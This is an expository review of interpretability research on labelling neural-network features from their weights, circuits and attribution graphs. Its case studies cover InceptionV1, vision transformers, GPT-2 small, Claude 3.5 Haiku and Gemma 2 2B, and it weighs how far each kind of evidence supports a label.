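*Visualizing Weights* compares a network's weights to the instructions of a compiled program. Researchers had rarely looked at weights beyond the first layer, partly because those weights are hard to interpret without context. First-layer weights apply to the colours of pixels, so they can be displayed as a picture. A weight of 0.8 between two hidden layers means nothing until we know what the neurons at both ends represent. Voss and colleagues use feature visualisations to show what neurons represent, and liken them to the variable names that a reverse engineer gives to a program's registers. They warn that a single picture of the weights at one position can't show several very different things that the position responds to.

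Another obstacle is that many important interactions are indirect. InceptionV1 often reduces a layer's output to a few intermediate neurons before the next large set of weights, and these neurons tend to be polysemantic. Voss and colleagues bypass them by multiplying the weights on either side, usually ignoring the nonlinearity between them. The products, which they call expanded weights, resemble the virtual weights between transcoder features. Expanded weights can clarify a label. For example, the strongest inputs to 3b:208 are neurons that compare black-and-white with colour, and expanding the weights one layer further back shows that together these inputs detect an absence of colour in the centre.

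Expanded weights can also hide a real influence. The boundary detector 3b:345 responds when fine texture meets a smooth area, whichever side the texture is on. In a simplified version, neuron A fires for texture on the left and neuron B for texture on the right, and both feed the boundary detector with a weight of 1. An earlier neuron, T, detects texture on the left and has a weight of +1 to A and −1 to B. The expanded weight from T to the boundary detector is (1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 0, which suggests that T is irrelevant. But if T fires at 3, A also fires at 3, while B outputs 0 because its total of −3 is cut off at zero, so the boundary detector receives 3. An analyst who relied on the expanded weight would wrongly conclude that the connections don't support the label.

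The number of weights is another problem. Voss and colleagues generally look at the largest ones, and say they don't know how much of the explanation lies in the many small ones. They sometimes summarise many weights as a few components. For six neurons that detect a change from fine to coarse patterns, two components were enough, one for each kind of pattern. But components can mix meanings, as neurons can. Choosing which weights to show also creates a risk of cherry-picking. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* addresses this by letting readers click on any neuron to see its 50 strongest connections in each direction.

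### Later work on vision features

Researchers have since moved from labeling neurons to labeling features learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Curve Detectors* had noted gaps in the orientations covered by the mixed3b neurons, partly filled by neurons that respond to two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the same network and found additional curve detectors in those gaps. The original list of ten neurons was therefore incomplete, though the label "curve detector" still held.

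Curve detectors also appear in vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and process them as tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) labelled about 6,600 SAE features by hand across all layers of three such models. In one model's second layer, each curve feature responds to a particular angle, and together they cover all angles. The researchers found early features much easier to label when they could see the patch that activated a feature most as well as the whole image. One feature for L-shaped corners fires only if the corner fits inside a patch, so "corner" would be too broad a label.

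The same study traced connections between features. In one circuit, line detectors feed a curve detector, as in InceptionV1. To test the connections more generally, the researchers switched off a circuit's features in one layer and measured the effect on its features in later layers. In the standard vision transformer, later activations fell by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% in randomly chosen circuits. The selected connections therefore affect later features, but much of the drop also occurs with random circuits. The method also averages each feature over all patches to keep the circuits small, which discards information about position. It could show that window and wheel features contribute to a car feature, but not that the windows have to be above the wheels. In InceptionV1, this spatial arrangement was the most informative part of the evidence.

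Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained transcoders whose features can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. They used these transcoders to score how much each layer contributes to the final representation of an image, and found that keeping the four highest-scoring of the 12 layers recovered the original model's accuracy. These scores apply to whole layers, so they don't test the label of any individual feature.

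## A GPT-2 feature named from its connections alone

The researchers who studied InceptionV1 already had labels in mind when they examined the weights. An analyst who knows what a feature is supposed to detect also knows what kind of circuit to look for, so finding one is weaker evidence than it seems. Dunefsky and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in blind case studies of GPT-2 small. They hid the text that activated a transcoder feature, guessed from the feature's connections what it responds to, and only then read the text.

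### The rules

In a blind study, the analyst can't see the tokens in any prompt. She knows a prompt only by its number in the dataset and a token only by its position. She may run the prompt through the model and see which features contribute to which others, as long as this doesn't directly show her a token. She may also use anything that depends only on the weights, including the input-token projection of any feature.

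The main reason for these rules is confirmation bias. Dunefsky and colleagues worried that analysts who had seen the top examples would overestimate how much they had learned from the circuits. Each layer's transcoder has more than 20,000 features, and the analyst has to decide which of the many contributors to take seriously. An analyst who already believes that a feature fires on citations will probably treat a contributor that responds to years as confirmation and dismiss the ones that don't fit as noise. The same contributor would also seem to confirm her label if she believed that the feature fires on the birth and death dates of historical figures. Dunefsky and colleagues also wanted to know whether circuits could be useful in larger models, where looking for patterns in examples might fail.

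The team chose its main feature, feature 355, because it was the 300th "live" feature in the layer 8 transcoder, not because it was easy to explain. They had already used the 100th and 200th for studies that were not blind. They chose layer 8 because they expected its features to be fairly abstract. The paper numbers the layers from 0, so layer 8 is the ninth of 12.

### Semicolons in citations

This feature is tc8[355], the paper's notation for feature 355 of the layer 8 transcoder. The team listed the inputs that activated it most strongly, without reading them. They started with input 5701, where the feature fired at 11.91 on the token at position 37.

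A search algorithm then traced what had made the feature fire. It calculated how much every earlier transcoder feature contributed at each position, including contributions that attention heads carried from earlier tokens, and kept the largest. It repeated the calculation for each feature it had kept, which extended the paths back towards the input, and kept only the strongest paths. For example, if the algorithm keeps five features in the first round and five contributors to each in the second, it has 25 paths and keeps the strongest five before continuing. The table shows the contributors the team used.

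| Position | Contributing feature | What its weights respond to |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | tc0[16632] and tc0[9188] | Semicolons |
| 37 | tc6[11831] | The same two semicolon features |
| 36 | tc0[13196] | Years, such as 1973, 1971, 1967 and 1966 |
| 35 | tc6[21046] | Two surname features |
| 31 | tc0[10109] | An opening parenthesis |

The analyst could read the meaning of the layer 0 features from the input-token projection. For the two layer 6 features, she first had to find the layer 0 features with the largest fixed weights to them. For tc6[21046], these were tc0[16382], which responds to Polish surnames, and tc0[5468], whose top tokens were English surnames such as "Burnett", "Hawkins" and "Robertson". The team concluded that tc6[21046] responds to surnames in general.

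They now had an opening parenthesis, a few unknown tokens, a surname, a year and a semicolon, so they guessed that tc8[355] fires on semicolons inside parenthetical academic citations. A second input gave a similar circuit, again with features for semicolons, years and an opening parenthesis. A layer 0 feature also contributed slightly, and its top tokens included "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer", an academic publisher.

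When Dunefsky and colleagues finally read the strongest examples, they found semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". A language model separately labelled the feature "semicolons used in citations or bibliographies" for Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features.

The guess was slightly too narrow, because the feature also fired, more weakly, on semicolons in parentheses that were not citations. The team suggests that tracing some of the weaker inputs might have revealed this. Hiding the text removed one source of bias, but the team still chose which inputs to trace by how strongly the feature fired. A blind label can therefore describe only the strongest activations, as an ordinary label can.

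The circuit also gives little information about what the feature does after it fires. According to Neuronpedia, the tokens that tc8[355] directly raises most include the fragments "pione", "yrinth" and "newcom", which have no obvious connection to citations. One of the tokens it lowers is the semicolon, which makes sense right after a semicolon but is hardly a function in itself. The label "semicolons in citations" is therefore well supported as a description of what triggers the feature, but the feature's effect remains unclear. It may mainly influence later features.

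### Why the ordinary version leaks the prompt

The analyst never saw the text of input 5701, but she came close to reconstructing it. Layer 0 features often respond to a single token or a small group of similar tokens, so she can often guess the token at a position from the features that fired there. If tc0[16632] is active at position 37, for example, that token is almost certainly a semicolon. With enough of these features, she could roughly reconstruct the prompt and look for a pattern in it, much as she would with ordinary examples.

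Dunefsky and colleagues therefore also ran restricted blind case studies, in which the analyst can't see any input-dependent information from layer 0, such as which layer 0 features fired on a prompt. She can still see which features in later layers contributed, and follow their fixed weights back to layer 0 to find what would generally activate them.

The restriction would have made tc8[355] much harder to name. The analyst could still have learned about the semicolon from tc6[11831] and the surname from tc6[21046]. But in the circuit above, the year and the opening parenthesis came directly from layer 0 features, so she would have lost both unless another feature in a later layer supplied them. A semicolon after a surname could appear in a citation, but also in a list of guests or committee members.

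Restricted studies rely more on fixed weights, but the features with the largest weights don't always contribute the most on real text. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this for two features. For each, they ranked the features of an earlier layer by fixed weight and by average contribution over a dataset, then compared the two rankings. For connections from layer 0 to a layer 5 feature, the rankings shared six of their top ten features and 22 of their top 50. For connections from layer 2 to a layer 8 feature, they shared three of the top ten and seven of the top 50.

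The surname feature's largest weights came from tc0[16382] and tc0[5468], but on one input that the team examined, three other layer 0 features contributed most. The label "surname" could still be correct, since different names may activate different layer 0 features. But the analyst inferred it from what could activate the feature, not from what had activated it on that input. Two later features are too few to estimate how often the rankings disagree this much.

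### Partial and failed guesses

The results for feature 355 were better than for some of the others. Dunefsky and colleagues list nine case studies in a table, two blind and seven restricted. They counted five guesses as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. They refer to nine case studies in one passage and eight in another, perhaps because the eight leave out feature 355.

One of the studies examined a feature that fires mostly on the word "caught". The team guessed from its connections that it also fired on synonyms, but the examples showed that this was too broad. A synonym can seem relevant in a circuit because words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings and may activate the same early features. The weights can show that "caught" and a synonym both push the feature upwards, but they may not show that only "caught" pushes it far enough to fire. Neuronpedia's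 machine-written label, "instances of the word 'caught'", also leaves out synonyms.

The circuit also missed a subtler pattern in how this feature responds to "caught" as a participle. The search keeps only the strongest paths, and Dunefsky and colleagues present this as a case where it failed to capture everything the model was computing. The analyst could have found the right word without knowing that the feature responds differently to some uses of it.

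The output side would have been more helpful here than for the citation feature. Neuronpedia's list of the ten tokens that the "caught" feature raises most includes "cheating", "asleep", "red" and "between". All four follow "caught" naturally, as in "caught red-handed" or "caught between". An analyst might well guess "caught" from this list alone, although it also contains "umber" and "Archdemon", which don't fit.

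One of the failures was tc8[479], which fires in passages of economic statistics. Working blind, the team guessed that it responds to wording like "with a total estimated". They describe it as a local-context feature, and such features are probably hard to name from a few strong paths. If many words each add a little evidence that a passage is about economics, a search that keeps the largest contributions will find a few of those words and may miss what they have in common.

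The team counted this guess as a failure, but another judge might have called it partly right, because Neuronpedia's label for the same feature, "phrases relating to estimated monetary values and financial assessments", also covers estimates. The team deserves credit for scoring itself strictly and publishing the code, but the example shows how much the tally depends on the judge.

### How much nine cases can prove

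The blind studies show that connections can be enough to name a feature. Naming a feature this way is stronger evidence than finding a plausible circuit for one whose examples are already known, because the guess about tc8[355] could have been wrong, and two other guesses were. We can't estimate from these studies how often the method works. With nine features, changing one verdict moves the success rate by 11 percentage points, and all the evidence comes from one small model.

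The people who developed the method also made the guesses and judged them. They didn't report a comparison with analysts who could see the examples, so we can't tell how much hiding the examples reduces accuracy. Nor did they test the guesses by using them to predict the feature's activations on new text, which would have left less room for judgement. For example, "semicolons in citations", which they counted as a success, would have scored lower on such a test because it misses semicolons in other parentheses.

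Some features are also much easier to name than others. In a separate survey, the team read the top examples of the first 30 live features in a layer 8 transcoder. Five fired on a single token regardless of context, four fired on different forms of one verb, 20 had more complex patterns, and one had no clear pattern. For the nine simplest features, the current token's contributions should be nearly enough to identify the label, so naming one of them blind is less impressive than working out that a feature fires on semicolons only in citations.

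Naming a feature from its connections also depends on what the analyst already knows. The circuit for tc8[355] did not contain the concept "citation", but the analyst recognised it because she knew how academics cite each other. She might have found all the right contributors to a feature for an unfamiliar file format and still not known what to call it.

The attribution calculation also takes attention patterns as given. A semicolon is inside parentheses only if the opening parenthesis before it hasn't been closed, and the model may partly compute this through its attention patterns. If so, the circuit shows that the parenthesis contributed but not how the model detected that it was still open.

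The transcoders are also imperfect copies of the MLPs. When the team replaced all 12 MLP layers at once, the model's average next-token prediction loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23. Keeping the original MLPs in layers 0 and 11 reduced it to 4.06. These two layers had the least accurate transcoders, and much of the evidence about tokens in the blind studies came from layer 0. The correct guess for tc8[355] suggests that the errors mattered little in that case, but they might matter more for a feature that depends on finer distinctions.

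Nobody appears to have published a blind replication on other features or a larger model. Later projects such as *Circuit Insights* (2025) have focused on automatically interpreting features from weights and circuits, which would make it possible to test far more than nine.

### Years in, later years out

Dunefsky and colleagues also examined a task whose mechanism other researchers had partly worked out. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". A sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 11, because a war can't end before it starts. Hanna and colleagues found MLP neurons that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

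The team knew the task and was looking for features that perform it, so this study wasn't blind. But it used features' connections to the output, which had played little role in the blind studies. For features in the layer 10 transcoder, the team calculated how strongly each two-digit year drives the feature and how much the feature then raises or lowers each possible answer. These calculations showed that the features respond to years, boosting later years and inhibiting earlier ones in the output.

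In an invented example, a feature fires when the starting year is in the 30s. It adds 2 to the logit of every answer from 40 to 99 and subtracts 2 from every answer from 00 to 29. For a war that started in 1735, this makes 1748 more likely and 1722 less likely. It doesn't help the model choose between 1734 and 1736, so other features have to do that. An analyst who read only the activating examples would probably label the feature "years in the 30s", which is accurate but gives only a topic. The output scores alone would suggest that the feature promotes large numbers in general. She needs both the examples and the scores to see that it promotes years later than the one it responded to.

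Feature tc10[5315], in the same layer, didn't fit this description because it changed the logits of all years by about the same amount. Adding 0.5 to every year's logit might make the model more likely to answer with a year, but it can't make 48 more likely than 22. So "greater-than" would be the wrong label for the feature's direct effect, even if its activating examples contained the same kinds of dates as those of the other features.

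A later study, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, found more disagreement between the two kinds of evidence. Researchers at the interpretability company trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers, on GPT-2 small. They selected the features that contributed most to the model's top answers on the 1711 prompt, then changed the starting year and measured how each feature affected every possible ending year.

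The strongest contributor to the answer 18 was a layer 8 feature that seemed to perform the comparison. In its activating examples, it fired on larger years in passages full of dates, including one written in Roman numerals. But its effect on the output hardly depended on the starting year. It mostly promoted numbers above 60, so it would favour 62 even if the war had started in 1790. The label "prefers large numbers" therefore describes this effect better than "greater-than".

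Another feature's examples came from timestamps, forum posts and technical specifications, where it fired just before numbers under 30. In this task, however, it affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, and it promoted numbers close to 11. Judged by that effect alone, it looks like a rule memorised for one case. Goodfire also found a fairly influential feature that did the reverse of the task, promoting low numbers and suppressing high ones when the starting year was below 27.

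In the strangest result, one feature promoted even answers and suppressed odd ones when the starting year was odd. In ordinary text, it fired most strongly just before the second half of a contrast, as on "and" in "pros and cons" or "or" in "right or wrong". Goodfire interprets this as an abstract feature for opposition, of which odd and even numbers are one instance. That would explain both observations, but an analyst can easily construct such an explanation after seeing them. An analyst who had seen only the number scores would probably have called it a parity feature, and the contrasting phrases would have been a real test of that guess.

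Goodfire doesn't know why the output effects and examples disagree so often. One possible reason is that the calculation scores each feature separately, while in the full model a feature's influence also depends on the others. The method may also transfer poorly to cross-layer transcoders, where each feature writes several vectors instead of one. Since the researchers chose all the features from a single prompt, some may have little to do with comparing years in general.

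## Addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and their neighbours in attribution graphs

Two numbers from 0 to 99 can be paired in only 10,000 ways, so researchers can record how a feature responds to the sum of every pair and compare the results with a label written from ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released by Anthropic in October 2024, which answers all these sums correctly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied some of the same features in text that hardly looks like arithmetic. Both teams used attribution graphs, which trace how the model produced one answer to one prompt.

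### Building the graph

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder that replaces all the model's MLPs. Its features can write to every later layer, which shortens the graph. Models often strengthen the same signal in consecutive layers, and ordinary transcoders need a new feature each time. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer version.

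The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. It reproduces the MLP outputs with a normalised error of 21.7%. This is too large to ignore, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes that hold the difference between the true and reconstructed outputs. They also freeze the attention patterns and the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream at their values from the original model's run. With these adjustments, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

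With these parts frozen, each contribution to a feature's input becomes an edge in the graph. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph can't show where their contents came from.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, most of which have little effect on the output. To prune the graph, the researchers ignore the signs of the edges and scale those entering each node to add up to 1, so that each edge represents a share of the node's input. They measure a node's influence by multiplying the shares along each path to the output and adding up the products. For example, if feature B supplies half of the output's input, and feature A supplies 0.4 of B's input and 0.1 of the output's directly, A's influence is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. By default, they keep the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the total influence, and then prune the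 edges between them. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

The pruning threshold affects which neighbours an analyst sees when checking a label. For one prompt about an acronym, the default threshold left 55 nodes in the graph, while a threshold of 95% left 236.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues examined the features active on the equals sign in the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They plotted each feature's activation for all 10,000 sums on a grid, with one number along each axis. A feature that responds to the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, and one that activates only for particular last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots. Within two-digit addition, the plot describes the feature's behaviour completely.

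The graph contains parallel paths. On one, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 feed a feature labelled "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any digit. This feeds features for sums ending in 5. On another, features for the approximate size of each number feed one for "about 36 plus about 60", which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The last digit alone would allow 85, 95 or 105, and the size alone would allow 91 or 93, but together they give 95.

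It may seem wasteful to have a separate feature for 6 + 9 when the model could detect sums ending in 5 directly. Ameisen and colleagues show that it can't do so in one step. Suppose a feature gets all its input from features that each respond to only one of the two numbers. Its total is an amount that depends on the first number, plus an amount that depends on the second, plus a constant. If T(6, 9) is the total when the numbers end in 6 and 9, then

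T(6, 9) + T(7, 8) = T(6, 8) + T(7, 9)

because both sides contain the same amounts. If 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both push the feature over its threshold, then 6 + 8 or 7 + 9 must do so as well, although neither sum ends in 5. The model therefore needs intermediate features for particular pairs of digits, which the team calls lookup-table features.

This argument lets an analyst reject a feature's label by examining only the feature's inputs. If everything upstream of a feature responds to one number at a time, "sum ends in 5" can't be an accurate label, however well it fits the examples. Connections are rarely this conclusive, and they are here only because the neighbours' behaviour is known exactly.

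The same structure appears in the fixed weights for other sums. The team looked only at features active on at least ten of the 10,000 problems, which removed many connections that have no useful effect. They found that features for saying a number ending in 5 receive input from the 6 + 9 feature, the 7 + 8 feature and others like them.

### A label that the examples got wrong

Ameisen and colleagues first labelled a "_6 + _9" feature "sum ends in 5". They were working from ordinary dataset examples and relied on what came next in the text, which was usually a number ending in 5. To notice the error, they would have needed examples of 7 + 8 or 2 + 3, where the feature does not activate. A list of activating examples leaves those out.

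The grid of 10,000 sums, which tests when the feature fires, distinguished the corrected label from the wrong one. The graph agrees with the corrected label, since the feature's inputs concern the digits 6 and 9 and its outputs concern sums ending in 5. But the correction relied on the grid, so the connections didn't replace behavioural evidence here. The graph shows that the wrong label seemed right because it described the feature's downstream neighbour.

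The team made many other mistakes with these features. They mixed up features for approximate sums at different scales. They also had trouble telling whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or those numbers were just common in the dataset. They expect labelling to be much harder for something like refusal, where there may be dozens of similar features and no grid to test them on.

### Sums inside citations and tables

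Lindsey and colleagues found that the "_6 + _9" feature also fires in passages with no plus sign. One passage cites an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. *Polymer* first appeared in 1960, so a volume's year of publication is its number plus 1959. For this citation, the sum is 36 + 1959, which adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Such citations are fairly common among the feature's examples, and an analyst who read several of them might label the feature "journal references" or "publication years".

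In a table of astronomical observations, the feature fired just before the model had to predict the minute when a measurement ended. The measurement had started at minute 6, earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the expected answer was minute 45.

In another example, a table of monthly costs, the figure rises from $26,880 to $35,820. Lindsey and colleagues explain the second figure as the first plus $8,970, but that sum is $35,850. The thousands still fit roughly, since 26 plus about 9 is 35, but the example shows how easily someone who already has the label in mind can find a sum in a page of numbers.

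The citation is better evidence because the team traced it. The graph for the year 1995 contained five features they recognised from plain addition problems, as well as features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. So the feature has similar neighbours in citations and in sums, and the journal features explain where the second number comes from. The label "_6 + _9" covers both uses, while a label about journals would cover only the citations.

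Asking the model how it adds would not have produced this label. When the team asked Haiku how it had worked out 36 + 59, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph for its answer to the sum in that conversation contained the same lookup-table and size features as before.

### Changing the features

To test the graph for 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their normal activations in the original model. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. We might expect this if the model now added 9 to 9, because 18 ends in 8. But when they suppressed the features for 9, the model answered 91, whereas the same reasoning predicts 92, because 6 plus 6 is 12. They warn against reading too much into either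 answer.

Suppressing the features for the approximate size of each number weakened the size path but did not affect the last digit. Suppressing the "_6 + _9" feature made the model spread its answers over a range of about five numbers. These answers were still close to the sum, but the model could no longer determine the last digit.

In a more specific test on the *Polymer* citation, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with one for "_9 + _9", and the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The addition labels imply this final digit, while a label about citations would give no reason to expect it. Suppressing the "_6 + _9" feature without replacing it had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it changed the prediction indirectly through the sum features.

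Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic. With attention frozen, a direct edge from one feature to another will almost certainly reappear as an effect on the second when researchers suppress the first, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Effects further downstream, especially on the model's answer, are the informative results. The researchers also typically try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect, and they often have to push features well beyond their normal activations. However, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust a label to fit the result.

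The effect of a lookup-table feature also depends on the rest of the prompt. When the model correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 still push it towards saying 9, but together with features for the type of expression, they also drive later features that use 9 as an intermediate step. The label "4 + 5" still describes what these features respond to, but "say a number ending in 9" would describe only part of what they do.

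### Grouping features into larger nodes

Each box in the simple diagrams in both papers is a supernode, a group of features that the researchers judged to play the same role on the prompt. In one prompt, for example, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The task was to make an acronym, which required only the word's first letter, so the researchers combined the three features.

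Ameisen and colleagues label and group features by hand. They may rely on a feature's activating examples, the tokens it promotes or its connections, depending on what matters for the mechanism they want to describe.

The researchers concede that grouping features is "inherently somewhat subjective". They tried to automate it by clustering decoder vectors or connections, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They also didn't measure how coherent the groups are, leaving readers to judge. If an analyst groups features because they share inputs, those inputs aren't independent evidence for the group's label.

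A group's label also may not fit its members on other prompts. In the graph for a question about Michael Jordan's sport, the supernode for his name includes a feature that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". It belongs in the group because of what it does on that prompt, but "Michael Jordan" would be a poor general label for it.

Even labels that sound simple can be too broad. Many graphs contain features labelled "say" followed by some word. The team looked for a true "say 'during'" feature, which would be active on all 12 prompts they had written for Haiku to complete with "during". Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features in larger transcoders tended to be narrower still. Grouping features into a supernode makes up for this on a single graph, but the same label may refer to different features on another.

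Lindsey and colleagues say their diagrams are simplifications that depend on subjective judgments. They also report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, so a graph as clear as the one for addition is unusual.

### How a graph can mislead about a label

A graph covers one prompt, and a feature may have other important neighbours on other prompts. An analyst who had traced only the *Polymer* citation would have seen journal features feeding "_6 + _9" and might have kept the label "journal references". The graph also leaves out inactive features, even if their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer that are active by default in conversations, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan would not normally show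 the suppressed features. The researchers found them by comparing prompts like this with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

Freezing attention hides other influences. When asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that fires on tokens following "(b)", but did not show why Haiku chose that option. The team then found three features that seemed to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these were crucial. Their influence ran through attention, so the lack of a clear path in the graph was not evidence against the label "correct answer".

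Sometimes the transcoder misses most of the relevant computation. In one example, Haiku refused a malware request with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had activated the refusal features.

The replacement model may also reach the same output in a different way from the original model. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the repeated Copenhagen features to a few in the first layer, so its graph no longer showed this mutual strengthening. If the strengthening also happens in the original model, the simpler graph misrepresents the inputs to the Denmark features.

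Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely the two models agree. Over 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph predicted, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. In a separate test on the 18-layer model, they changed activations in both the replacement and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A label that depends on a feature's near neighbours therefore has better support than one that depends on a long path.

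### Testing labels against random features

These studies took a lot of expert labour, and outsiders had no access to Haiku's activations. In *Circuit-Tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released a public library for finding feature circuits and connected it to Neuronpedia. In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi (2025) then tried to automate the labelling, citing an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours per prompt.

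The method uses graphs from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. A language model lists the concepts it expects in a graph and writes roughly five short prompts that vary them. For the prompt "The company that makes the iPhone was founded by", these include "A famous product is the iPhone" and "The founder of Apple is Steve Jobs". A program records where each feature fires most strongly on each prompt and uses fixed rules to name the feature. A feature that always peaks on "iPhone" is named "iPhone". A feature in a later layer that peaks on words like "is" probably promotes whatever comes next, so its name comes from a nearby content word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

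In the first version, the only evidence for these groups was descriptive. Their members peaked on the same token more consistently than members of groups formed by vector similarity (0.425 against 0.183), but the rules use those same peaks to form the groups, so some of the advantage comes from the grouping method itself.

A revision from June 2026, written with Gonçalo Paulo, tests the labels by using them to change the model's answers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne, the model outputs Indianapolis. The researchers suppress the features labelled as Indiana and its capital, and amplify the features labelled as Minnesota and its capital in the graph for a Minnesota city. If the labels are right, the answer should change to Saint Paul, and in this case it does. A swap counts as a success if the new answer appears anywhere in the continuation.

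As a control, the researchers repeated each swap with random features from outside all the labelled groups, matching the number of features and their distribution over the layers to those in the original swap. The table gives the percentage of successful swaps after a search for the best strength.

| Domain | Pairs | All labelled features | Best of seven selections | Matched random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
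| US states | 2,450 | 43.1% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Books | 90 | 15.6% | 77.8% | 0% |
| Products | 132 | 25.8% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 90 | 11.1% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The highest figures are inflated because each pair had seven chances to succeed, one for each combination of the three kinds of feature (such as city, state and capital). The column for all labelled features is a fairer comparison with the control, which had three random draws per pair and still rarely produced the right answer. But using every labelled feature was often a poor choice. For books, changing the features for the character named in the prompt almost always made the swap fail, perhaps because those features represent the content of the prompt rather than the answer to be given.

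In three of the four domains, the control's random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but they didn't lead the model to the intended new answer. Suppressing an answer is therefore weak evidence for a label. The change from 1995 to 1998 is more convincing than any of the suppressions in the addition studies, because the labels predicted which digit would appear.

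Birardi also compared the automatic labels with human ones, using a public graph for the question about the state containing Dallas. The researchers tried to make the model answer "Austin" to prompts about 49 other states. They succeeded for 40 states using the automatic labels and for 38 using the human labels, which covered only 22 features. Using the 100 most influential features without labels, they succeeded for six. They succeeded for none when they shuffled the human labels among the same 22 features, which changed the features selected for each swap. This is strong evidence that the labels contain usable information, although it comes from a single graph and the test without labels tried only one selection of features.

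All the swaps use two-step factual questions in English on one small model, and the researchers tuned the labelling rules by hand on pilot graphs. Some failed swaps still suggest that particular labels are wrong. To turn a question about Windows into one about Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, the researchers amplified the features labelled as the company. The model should have named the company's founder, Palmer Luckey, but its most likely next word was "Rift", the name of the headset. Birardi suggests that these features actually represent the product, but that explanation would need a separate test.

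## Features that respond to one thing and promote another

Feature 91 in layer 21 of a transcoder for Gemma 2 2B (L21F91) fires on the word "on" and on certain verbs. According to *Circuit Insights*, its main effect is to help the model produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". An analyst who read only its activating examples might label it "the preposition 'on'" and treat the verbs as noise. The inputs and outputs suggest different labels, so one of the labels may be wrong.

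The evidence for the effect comes from CircuitLens, a labelling method that has the model generate 15 more tokens after the feature fires and calculates which of them the feature contributed to. After "shall be conducted on", the model continued with "the basis of the results". After an input ending in "is proposed", it began a new sentence with "The mechanism is based on". The feature contributed to "based on", several tokens after the end of the input, so a check of only the next token would have missed this. In a third example, the model wrote that some astronomical targets "were selected from" a survey, and the feature contributed to "from". The feature may therefore have a slightly broader function than promoting the two phrases, perhaps introducing whatever a study or choice relies on.

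Both names could be right, since "on" often comes before "the basis of". Many features in layer 21 also link a word to its usual continuation, such as "apologize" to "for" or "will" to "be".

### Descriptions written from the output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested whether labels written from activating examples also describe what features do to the output. They compared these labels with descriptions from two output-side methods. VocabProj, which uses only the weights, gives a language model the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in a feature's output-token projection and asks it to describe the feature. TokenChange measures the feature's effect by running the original model on 32 random texts while holding the feature at a high activation. It then asks a language model for a description based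 on the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most.

The researchers tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five, by any amount. For the output test, the researchers changed the feature's activation while the model continued openings such as "I think that". They did the same with two random features. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

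The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed for three groups of SAE features. "Residual" features come from the residual stream and "MLP" features from the output of MLP layers.

| Evidence given to the labelling model | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP: input / output | GPT-2 small, residual: input / output | GPT-2 small, MLP: input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56.4 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 44.1 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
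| VocabProj | 20.2 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
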